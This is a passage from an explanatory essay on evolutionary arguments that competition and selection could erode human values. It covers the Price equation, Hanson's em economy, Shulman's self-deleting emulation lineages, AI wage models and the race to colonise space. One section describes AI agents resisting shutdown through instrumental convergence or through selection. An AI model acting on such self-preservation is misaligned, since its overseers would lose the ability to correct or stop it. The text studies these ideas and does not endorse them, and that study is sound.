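# Evolutionary arguments about AI expansion and the erosion of human values, 1994 to 2026

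## What natural selection requires, and two ways to argue that agents will seek power

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) start from competition. If some kinds of advanced agents copy themselves, expand or gather resources faster than others, they will eventually make up most of the population, whether or not anybody wanted that. Human values may disappear in the process, because the agents that multiply fastest need not share them. The economist Robin Hanson developed versions of this argument in the 1990s for software copies of human brains and for space colonization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up in 2004, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano did so in 2019. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection favors AIs over humans. Researchers have since disputed the premises, modeled them and tested them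 experimentally.

Biologists developed the theory of natural selection for plants and animals, and all of these writers apply it to software, firms or spacefaring civilizations. Whether it applies to them depends on what the theory requires.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection is the change that occurs in a population when its members differ, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of copies. The usual list of requirements comes from *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and the reproductive success of parents correlates with that of their offspring. The principles don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would satisfy them, as genetic inheritance does. Selection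 doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other.

The third principle needs correcting. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that a trait can spread even if success is not inherited. If tall individuals leave more offspring this year, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no advantage from then on. Offspring only have to inherit the trait. With that change, which Lewontin's later versions include, the conditions are variation, inheritance and differential propagation. Hendrycks applied them to AI in this form.

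Copied Facebook posts meet all three requirements. Before the site had a share button, users had to repost a friend's status update by pasting the text by hand. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, traced thousands of such texts between 2009 and 2011. One began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day. Users copied an early wording more than 470,000 times. About 11% of all copies of the message introduced some change and the rest were exact, so there was both variation and inheritance. When somebody changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", later copies on that branch kept the change. Wordings also spread at different rates. Variants of messages that taunted readers by saying most wouldn't copy them but a worthy few would averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05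 for variants overall. Variants into which someone had accidentally pasted bits of Facebook's own page text did about a quarter as well as those without it. None of this required the posts to want to spread or anyone to deliberately make them more contagious.

In the same data, however, a few variants were far more popular than the rest. Adamic and colleagues could reproduce most of that inequality with a model in which every copy has the same chance of being copied again and errors appear at a fixed rate. In this model, a variant can become hugely popular by appearing early and being lucky. A trait's being common is therefore only weak evidence that selection made it common. Stronger evidence would also show that the trait makes the variants that carry it spread faster.

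Fitness here means the expected rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants in a given environment. The definition uses a rate because variants with the same number of offspring can grow at different speeds. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both split into two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual has two offspring, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. A variant's advantage can also depend on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments on self-copying RNA in which, with a chemical inhibitor present, a mutant strain doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strain every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute.

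### The Price equation

Even when all three conditions hold, a population may stay as it is. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives a simple case: taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but their offspring tend to be slightly shorter than they are, and the two effects cancel. An equation that George Price developed in the early 1970s, beginning with *Selection and Covariance* (1970), keeps separate accounts of the two effects. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

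Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, z̄ is its population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. An individual's fitness is w, and w̄ is the average fitness. The first term on the right is the part due to selection. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the two are unrelated. The second term covers transmission. For each parent, Δz is its offspring's average trait value minus its own, and E(w·Δz) averages those differences over all parents, giving more weight to parents with more descendants. This term includes mutation, copying error, learning and anything else that makes descendants differ from their ancestors.

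To derive the equation, start with a type that makes up a fraction q of the parents. It makes up a fraction q·w/w̄ of the next generation. The change in the average trait is then the total of two sums over all types. The first sum multiplies the change in each type's fraction by the parents' trait value. The second multiplies the change in each type's trait by its new fraction. Rewriting the first sum as a covariance and the second as an average gives the equation.

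Suppose half of a population of agents is acquisitive (z = 1) and leaves an average of 1.1 copies each, while the other half is not (z = 0) and leaves 1.0. Average fitness is 1.05. The covariance of fitness (w) and z is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, or 0.55 − (1.05 × 0.5) = 0.025. Dividing by average fitness gives 0.024. If copying is perfect, the second term is zero, so the acquisitive share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If the fitnesses stay the same, it passes 99% after 49 generations.

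If 5% of the acquisitive agents' copies revert to the other type, the selection term stays the same, but the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05) = −0.0275, or −0.026 after division by 1.05. This slightly outweighs the gain from selection, so the acquisitive share falls to about 49.8%. From an even split, a reversion rate of about 4.5% would cancel the 10% copying advantage. As acquisitive agents become rarer, average fitness falls and their relative advantage grows, so their share settles at 45%. The trait vanishes only if more than about 9% of copies revert. An earlier article in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), treats this kind of balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission in general form.

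Faithful copying thus matters as much as advantage, and anyone who predicts a takeover by acquisitive agents needs a premise about each. Duplicating a file copies software faithfully. It is less clear that a successor that a developer trains from scratch will inherit its predecessor's dispositions.

The equation cannot supply either premise. It is an identity that holds for any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants, so some critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one in the mathematical sense, but replies that restating a quantity in an equivalent form can still reveal something. The critics are right that the fitnesses and the error rates have to come from observation or from a model. Forecasts beyond a single generation have to come from those sources too. The figures of 49 generations and 45% above also assume that the environment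 does not change.

### One behavior, two explanations

An optimality argument explains why an AI agent avoids shutdown by what the agent is trying to achieve. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess program whose only aim is to win. It cannot win if somebody turns it off in mid-game, so it has a reason to keep running until the game ends. Almost any other goal would give it a similar reason, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), name this as their main ground for expecting AI agents to acquire a goal of self-preservation. The general thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states it in terms of ignorance about an agent's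 goals. If the final goals are picked at random, a rational agent will more likely than not pursue the means in question. Power-seeking theorems prove results of this sort for particular kinds of decision problem. The reasoning requires an agent that has goals, can foresee that shutdown would frustrate them, and chooses the better plan. It doesn't require rivals or descendants, so it would apply even if only one AI were ever built.

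A selection argument explains the same behavior by which agents survive. Imagine a company running a thousand agents that, by accident of training, respond differently to a stop command. Some stop at once. Others finish their current task first, or have work spread over so many systems that they are difficult to remove. Each month the staff clear out old agents, miss more of the second kind, and build new ones from those still running. After enough rounds, most of the agents are hard to switch off, though none has ever reasoned about shutdown. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs "need not intend to maximize their fitness" for evolutionary pressure to make them behave as though they did. This argument requires a population, inheritance and differences in propagation, and which traits spread depends on who does the copying. If the staff delete the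 agents that are slow to stop and copy those that stop promptly, the same process produces obedient agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar, general objection: people select AI for usefulness, which should favor submissive, even sycophantic systems over domineering ones.

### Value drift

Value drift is change over time in the values that a population or lineage holds, whatever the cause. The Price equation separates the causes into two terms. Let z be the weight an agent gives to human welfare. If agents with lower z leave more copies, average z falls even if no agent changes its values. This is selective drift, and it appears in the covariance term. Average z can also fall because copies differ from their originals, or because agents change through experience, retraining or persuasion and pass the change on. These non-selective causes appear in the transmission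 term.

Chance is non-selective too, but harder to place. In a small population one lineage may outgrow another by luck, and since the equation counts actual descendants, the luck lands in the covariance term and looks like selection. Telling them apart takes repeated trials or some knowledge of the mechanism. (Biologists use "drift" for this random component alone, which makes "value drift" a slightly unfortunate name for the whole.)

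Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat the two main causes separately in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They discuss evolutionary pressure as a consequence of racing between developers. They list "goal drift", which they compare to the way people gain and lose goals over a lifetime, among the ways humans could lose control of an AI, along with the possibility that an AI might find it rational to seek power.

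The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better copying and error correction reduce transmission losses. An agent's efforts to guard its goals, which Tarsney lists among the proposed convergent means, would also reduce them, because an agent that wants paperclips will, by default, resist any change that would make it want something else. But none of this reduces the covariance term. In the worked example, perfect copying lets the acquisitive type take over, and an agent that protects its goals supplies the fidelity that selection depends on. A population can therefore lose the values that most of its members started with even if every member keeps its own. Preventing that means changing which agents leave the most copies, or ending the competition between them.

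### Samuel Butler's machines

The idea that machines might evolve by something like selection is almost as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy soon after emigrating to New Zealand and, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, published an anonymous dialogue about the book in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed Cellarius, in which he asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as master of the earth and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

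Butler's mechanism was closer to breeding than to selection in the wild. He proposed that among machines, "subservience to the use of man" has played the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. In his example, watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction, because people prefer them. This would now be called domestication, in which breeders or users select for traits they want. Yet Butler expected the breeders to end up in the inferior position. As machines became more useful, more people would spend their lives tending them, until humans stood to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. He thought the machines would probably treat people well, since they would need human help to reproduce, at least until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He then called for the destruction of every machine,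 and added that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to say how much of this Butler meant seriously.

Lo and Zhao (2026) quote the remark about kind treatment at the start of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, and build a mathematical model to find out when dependence on humans would favor AI that benefits them. They also point to a later forerunner, a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin on artificial life, meaning software and other human-made systems that reproduce themselves. Farmer and Belin thought that early forms would rely on people to reproduce and evolve, but that this partnership could give way to autonomous systems that modify themselves. They urged people to start shaping the process before it moved beyond human control.

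## Copied minds and falling wages: Hanson's upload economy, 1994 to 2016

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described software that could pay for its own reproduction, whereas Butler's machines needed people to reproduce. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing human-level intelligence from scratch would be one of the hardest problems anyone had taken on. He thought copying an existing brain might be easier. Scientists would only have to learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, respond to their inputs. They could then take a particular brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson called such a model an upload. It would act as the original person did, much as a program moved to a new computer still works even if the programmer who moved it never understood it.

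An upload would have the person's skills, memories and motives. It could copy itself as soon as somebody supplied the hardware, and the copy could start work the same day.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an upload who practices contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and she would keep her job, spouse and possessions while the copy started from nothing. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which for her means that its wages, plus interest on any starting money, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy starts out owing the price of its own brain and body to a lender who funds it because they expect to be repaid, not out of generosity.

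Suppose, using invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and this upload would accept $10, including loan payments. At $100, she is happy to add copies and investors are happy to fund them. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the wage, but copying remains worthwhile until the wage falls to about $10. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them are her copies, and most lawyers who want more than $10 have lost their jobs.

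Even if most uploads refused such terms, the wage would be the same as long as a few capable uploads accepted them, enough that they couldn't conspire to keep pay high, and nobody stopped them by force. The argument also extends to trades in which no upload is trained, since a copy could borrow money to learn one. Hanson expected some delays. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would be safe from competition for longer than programmers, and a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative work.

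### Why copying would let evolution catch up

Hanson also accepted a Darwinian argument about ordinary human populations. If children inherit values, the values that produce the largest sustainable population should prevail after enough generations. On this view, low birth rates in Europe are a temporary mismatch between old values and new surroundings, and a small group that prizes large families could eventually outnumber everyone else. He mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious community that had averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child survives and has a family of the same size, such a population grows 4.5-fold each generation and, with 25-year generations, doubles about every 11 or 12 years.

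Even so, he thought this process too slow to matter soon. Wealth per person had been rising for only about a dozen generations. Economic growth had been accelerating, and if that continued, the economy would soon grow faster than people could have babies, so wealth per person would rise whatever people valued. Circumstances were also changing too quickly for selection to adapt people to them.

Uploads would remove these limits. Their numbers could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies, and copies would need no childhood or schooling. A copy would start with exactly the values of its original, whereas children pick up many of their values from people other than their parents. The transmission term of the Price equation is therefore zero at the moment of copying.

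The first stage would be especially quick because it needs no new variation. As wages fell, the values of the few original uploads willing to do the most work for the least pay would soon dominate. After that, values could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay their loans. This resembles domestication more than natural selection, since someone is choosing whom to copy.

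### Which values win

In Hanson's account, an upload buys its reproduction directly, so selection should favor values that give the whole copy lineage the highest long-term financial return, whether it invests in copies, skills or rest. Uploads who copied themselves for the pleasure of having company would become numerous for a while, then lose out in both wealth and population. Those who were shy about copying would also lose out. Uploads would therefore not become as poor as possible, but they would keep only the leisure that made them more productive.

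Hanson also expected a more relaxed attitude to death to spread among uploads. Some opportunities pay well on average even though any one copy will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. A person who regards that as death will decline them. Another might regard it as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because the original still exists and only the experiences since copying are gone.

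Hanson expected more caution about risks to a lineage as a whole, with values roughly logarithmic in short-term returns. For example, if a yearly venture is equally likely to triple the stake or lose it, staking everything gives the highest average return, 50% a year, but a lineage that does so has about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years. A lineage that stakes a quarter of its wealth each year typically grows by about 6% a year. Selection over many rounds would leave lineages that protect their total wealth but care little about losing single members. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change, but raising a child would be a poor investment when adults can be copied.

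Hanson expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, so almost everyone could end up better off. People who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. If voters insisted on doing something, he wanted politicians to tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban copying, though he admitted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He thought delay would make the eventual change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. He also wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

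All of this protects people's wealth but does nothing to keep their values common. Hanson acknowledged this, saying that those who didn't want to be copied should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

### *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson developed the scenario at book length. He now called uploads "ems", short for emulations, and assumed competitive markets with little regulation. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% without that condition.

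He gave the wage rule most plainly in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for a type of job falls to the sum of three costs:

wage = hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

Hardware is the cost of renting and running the computer. The premium is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job, since one em with no rival could charge more. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour, training costs $1 million, and each copy works 10,000 hours. If there is only one copy, training adds $100 an hour and the wage is $101 plus the premium. With 10,000 copies, training adds one cent an hour and the wage is $1.01 plus the premium. Expensive skills become nearly as cheap as simple ones. Hanson concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers would no longer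 cost much more than janitors. His colleague Bryan Caplan quoted the passage on Econlib when the book came out.

In the same passage, Hanson keeps his two conditions from 1994, that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves and that they must not organize against competing. He estimates that 1,000 scanned people, with 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds available, should be enough to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

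The people copied would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expected the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages. Ems would be workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Most would also be short-lived because of the wage rule. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen must pay for 24 hours of hardware with eight hours' wages, which comes to $3 per working hour in the example. A copy that starts the day rested, works eight hours and then ends costs only $1 per working hour. Hanson calls such copies "spurs" and expected them to do most of the work, although they lose whatever they learned on the job. Longer-lived ems would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and would retire to live slowly and cheaply.

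Hanson estimated that the em economy would double about once a month, based partly on how quickly factories can produce their own mass in machines and partly on the size of earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The era might last only a year or two, but the typical em would run a thousand times faster than a human and so experience a millennium or more. Caplan replied on Econlib that zoning, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would get in the way, and that he would be amazed if growth rates even doubled. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that one could have said the same before each earlier jump, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

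Ordinary humans would live on their investments. If the economy doubled every month, an investment that kept pace with it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But Caplan pointed out that about a hundred generations of ems would pass in one human year, so even if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

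### Copies that sacrifice themselves for their lineage

Emulations that don't much mind being deleted could cooperate in ways that ordinary workers can't. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses the word superorganism for a group of related emulations that would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save a member's state at peak alertness, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also test teaching methods or changes to the emulation software on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the others. The members' willingness to be deleted matters because emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape.

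Regular deletion would also limit value drift. Copies of a well-tested saved state all begin with the same known loyalties. If each copy runs only briefly, experience has little time to change those loyalties, so the copies could trust one another without courts or contracts.

This makes selection act on lineages rather than on individual running copies. A willingness to be deleted can spread even though deleted copies leave no descendants, because the saved original has the same trait and is copied more often when its copies are so productive. Sterile worker ants spread their genes through the queen in much the same way. Within each lineage, resetting keeps the transmission term of the Price equation close to zero.

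Shulman argued that the necessary attitudes already exist. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might think that deletion is death but accept it anyway, as a soldier might accept death for a country. Even a selfish emulation would have some reason to encourage such loyalty. If emulation A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other. With wages already at subsistence, a lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid the others for hardware and leave them unable to pay for their own existence.

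A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, and would be disadvantaged in war. If a first strike destroyed the enemy but retaliation killed 90% of the attacker's population, self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while members of a superorganism would see losses that new hardware could soon replace.

Shulman concluded that copied minds could both reduce and increase the danger to human values. Identical, trustworthy copies could staff an army or police force, and joint teams from rival lineages could enforce treaties. That would make it easier to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could end the kind of competition that Bostrom had warned in 2004 could strip uploads of what people value. But it would also make it easier for a bad government to last forever. Shulman therefore wanted people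 to choose and test the first emulations with great care. He called the paper a brief sketch, and it doesn't estimate how large the advantage would be after subtracting the learning lost with each deleted copy. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

### Caplan's objection: the docile would be copied

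*The Age of Em* relies heavily on analogy. Hanson reasons that because ems are copies of people, they will act as people usually do in the same situation. Caplan objected on Econlib that this fails if employers handpick the people to be copied. He argued that they would surely pick the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint.

He later explained his reasoning on Bet On It. Most humans, and therefore the law, would not see ems as human. At first humans would control which brains they copied and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so self-interested owners could treat the copies as slaves. Such owners normally hold back because they don't know how much a worker can do. With ems they could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then demand the same performance from the rest under threat of pain.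 Owners would have little reason to fear a revolt, since they would have bred their ems for docility, like farm animals.

Hanson first answered that this exaggerates a difference of degree. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and employees today accept more ranking and orders than most foragers would have, yet we still understand all of these people by analogy with ourselves. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he also noted that he and Caplan agreed that competition would select for the most productive combination of people, training and mental adjustments. The most productive people alive are then the best evidence of what it would select, and the ones he knew were nothing like robots.

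In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery. Owners relied on pain and close control for work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. In complex jobs they more often gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. Buyers in the American South paid more for artisan skills and for a guarantee that a slave was not sick or likely to run away, but Hanson found no data on what they paid for docility. In personality research, docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts. Hanson also argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would be successful volunteers from a society that forbids slavery.

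Caplan was not persuaded. In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, he wrote that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into compliance. He also thought modern workers would be much more profitable as slaves than as free employees, since free workers can threaten to quit.

The wage rule greatly weakens that last point. An owner who pays an em nothing still has to pay for its hardware and training, so in the example the owner saves only the premium. Hanson had similarly told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are close to subsistence. But thin margins also support Caplan's argument for docility, because even a small saving on supervision could decide which clan gets the work. Historical evidence can't show how far this would go, since no slave owner or employer could test a thousand versions of the same worker.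 Selection would probably make ems more compliant than we are, but Caplan cited no studies of worker productivity to support the much stronger claim that it would leave them with hardly any personality.

If Caplan is right, selection still changes the values of the working population, but toward obedience rather than expansion. He found this reassuring. He doubted that ems would be conscious, and thought that such docile ems would pose no serious threat to people.

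Alexander feared a similar loss of personality by another route. Hanson had suggested that many productive ems might accept adjustments that suppressed their sexuality. Alexander imagined also giving them permanent stimulants without side effects and letting employers control their reward centers. Competition could then produce workers who never wanted to think about anything except their task. Hanson asked readers to consider the em world from the perspective of its inhabitants, most of whom would be glad to exist. Alexander granted that this is hard to dispute on utilitarian grounds if selection has filled the world with people who love working eighteen hours a day, but he still wanted to defend the values we have now, however arbitrary. He and Hanson disagree more about whether the approval of the people competition selects should count in its favor than about what competition would do.

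### The wage argument without brain scans

Hanson told io9 that AI researchers he had asked typically reported progress of 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. At that rate, getting the rest of the way would take another two to four centuries. AI has advanced far faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument applies to AI as well as to brain emulations, because it requires only a substitute for human labor that factories can produce in quantity.

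Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to human pay in such an economy. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In the long run the wage for work that computers also do is

W = A × CEU

where CEU, for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work a person with that skill can do, and A is the output that one more unit of compute would produce. If replacing an hour of a lawyer's work takes two units of compute, and each unit could produce $30 elsewhere, she earns $60. Nobody would pay her more, and competition stops anyone from paying her less, because hiring her frees $60 worth of compute. Hanson's hardware term thus sets the pay of humans as well as of copies.

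Restrepo proves that labor's share of income falls toward zero as compute grows, but that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before it existed, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, such a move can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

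The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the AI-free zone have to compete for those with everyone else, and the argument no longer holds. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of both. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks it would eventually be decisive. In his model, output depends on labor, capital and a fixed amount of land. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function and AI multiplies both labor and capital by 1,000, wages fall by half unless technology improves enough to compensate. Barnett expects it to do so for some time, perhaps many years, but not indefinitely, because physics limits how productive anything can become.

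In the past, wages could not stay below what a human needs to live, because workers died and labor became scarcer. If AI can replace workers, wages could fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be far lower. Barnett estimated the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He added that comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, guarantees people useful work but not a wage they can live on. People could still live well on dividends or welfare payments, as Hanson had hoped.

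Some jobs might never be automated. Restrepo distinguishes work that is essential to growth from work that isn't, such as hospitality or live performance, and thinks much of today's employment may be of the second kind. Fortune (2026) summarized this as most jobs not being important enough to bother replacing. Such jobs would survive because their wages would be lower than the cost of the compute needed to automate them. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) adds that total human labor shrinks only if firms adopt AI faster than the amount of work grows.

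None of these models includes a decision like the contract lawyer's. She makes a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living at the going wage. Such decisions connect wages to values in Hanson's argument, because as pay falls, the population comes to consist of those who will accept it. A company runs another copy of an AI program when the program earns more than it costs, whatever pay the program might accept. Wages can therefore fall to the cost of hardware without any change in what the workers value. Selection could still change the values of AI systems, but it would act on whatever makes developers and customers run one system rather than another, and low pay is no reason to expect them to prefer systems that seek to expand.

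## The race for unclaimed space: Hanson's 1998 model and the replies to it

In Hanson's upload economy, somebody always decides which minds to copy, even if it is only the lender who pays for the hardware. Beyond the solar system, there may be nobody to make that decision. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of colonist would then lead an expansion into space. The cosmic commons are resources in space that nobody owns yet and that go to whoever arrives first.

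The question came partly from astronomers looking for extraterrestrial intelligence, who have to guess how advanced civilizations behave. Some had guessed on evolutionary grounds that they would be peaceful. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after inventing terrible enough weapons, so those that last long enough to colonize a galaxy are the least likely to behave like imperialists. Michael Papagiannis similarly thought that the distances between stars would weed out civilizations that couldn't give up material growth. These are also selection arguments, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Hanson's. Sagan and Newman considered what a civilization has to survive before it spreads, while Hanson considered what happens among its colonies afterwards, so a species might be peaceful enough to survive its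 own weapons and still produce colonies that race each other.

### What the model assumes

The model treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A colony begins when a seed lands at an oasis. The colony grows on local resources and then launches its own seeds, which fly well past the nearest oases. Some seeds break down or hit dust on the way, so fewer survive longer trips. A seed that arrives at an occupied oasis is too weak to try another. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nothing travels faster than light.

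Hanson needs several more assumptions for selection to determine what happens at the front. He assumes that nobody enforces property rights in virgin oases, which seems plausible if the seeds an authority would have to police are already moving at a substantial fraction of light speed. He also assumes that colonists' values vary, or change often enough to produce variety, that each colony is free to act on its own, and that the wave travels a long time before it meets one from somewhere else. Together with the assumption that daughter colonies tend to share their parents' strategies, these conditions provide the variation, inheritance and differential propagation that natural selection requires.

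Slower colonists fall behind, so after enough generations the front of the colonization wave contains only the descendants of those who moved as fast as anyone can sustain, even if no colonist started out wanting to win a race. To find out what these descendants would be like, Hanson works out which strategy moves the front fastest. He uses the mathematics of optimal choice, but in his model selection determines what the colonists optimize, whereas the power-seeking theorems take an agent's goals as given.

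### How fast the front moves

Let x be the distance from a colony to the next one it founds, and T the time from one landing to the next. A seed flying at speed v spends x/v of that time in flight, which leaves T − x/v for growth at the oasis. The expected number of seeds that arrive is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A)

R is what the colony has accumulated after growing for that long, minus the fixed amount of resources needed for a launching facility. C is the amount needed for one more seed, so the colony launches R/C seeds. A is the number it has to launch for one to survive a flight of length x. The front advances by x every T years, so the colonists at the leading edge are those whose strategy maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If G stays below 1, the lineage dies out.

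Suppose, using invented figures, that a colony can launch 100 seeds after growing for 100 years, a million after 200 years, or 100 million after 400. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives each 10 light-years. Of 100 seeds, 10 survive the first 10 light-years and one survives the next 10, so 100 seeds can reach 20 light-years. A million can reach 60 light-years, and 100 million can reach 80.

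| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years in flight | Speed of the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 light-years | 40 | 20/140 = 0.143 of light speed |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 60 light-years | 120 | 60/320 = 0.188 of light speed |
| 400 | 100,000,000 | 80 light-years | 160 | 80/560 = 0.143 of light speed |

Colonists who wait 200 years before leaving win the race. Those who leave after 100 years make too many short hops, and those who wait 400 years gain only 20 more light-years for twice the delay.

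Hanson's first result is that at a stable leading edge, on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to colonize another. If a colony instead aims, after its 200 years, for oases only 50 light-years away, ten of its seeds survive and its lineage multiplies tenfold every generation. But it advances only 50 light-years every 300 years, or 0.167 of light speed, and after 10,000 years it is about 200 light-years behind the lineage that travels 60 light-years at a time. Any lineage that is growing in number at the front has more survivors than it needs, so it could advance faster by accepting heavier losses. The lineage that stays in front has already done this as far as it can, and routinely loses 999,999 of every million seeds.

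The waiting time depends on how fast the colony is growing. A tenfold increase in seeds lets them travel 10 light-years farther. A front moving at 0.188 of light speed covers that distance in 53 years. The extra flight takes 20 years, which leaves 33, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the colony can multiply its seeds tenfold in less than 33 years. In the example, tenfold growth takes an average of 25 years during the second century and 100 years after that.

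If growth is still speeding up, a colony that was right to wait this long has even more reason to wait a little longer. The best time to leave therefore comes only after growth has begun to slow. Hanson proves this for leading-edge seeds that face the same risk in every light-year, and for any colony in a wave that has settled into a steady shape. He also tentatively concludes that if the first colonists behave like those whom selection would later favor, our descendants won't leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has tended to accelerate through history, starts to slow.

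Making a seed twice as hard to destroy also reduces the number needed for one survivor to the square root of the original number. In the example, a thousand such seeds could replace a million ordinary ones, so a colony would be willing to spend up to a thousand times as many resources on each.

In Hanson's model, colonists in a steadily moving wave have what he calls "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. The wave keeps its shape as it moves, so the value of landing a seed depends on how far behind the front it lands, not on the date. Near the front in the example, a landing at a given star is worth only a tenth as much if it happens 33 years later, because the front has moved on by about 6 light-years. But a landing a million years from now is worth as much as one today if it is equally close to the front at that time. A colony would therefore give up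 one seed now for any project that reliably yielded slightly more than one in the same relative position a million years later. Hanson suggests that this might matter for research, although his model holds technology fixed. Selection for speed thus needn't make colonists short-sighted about returns that keep up with the front.

### What the wave leaves behind

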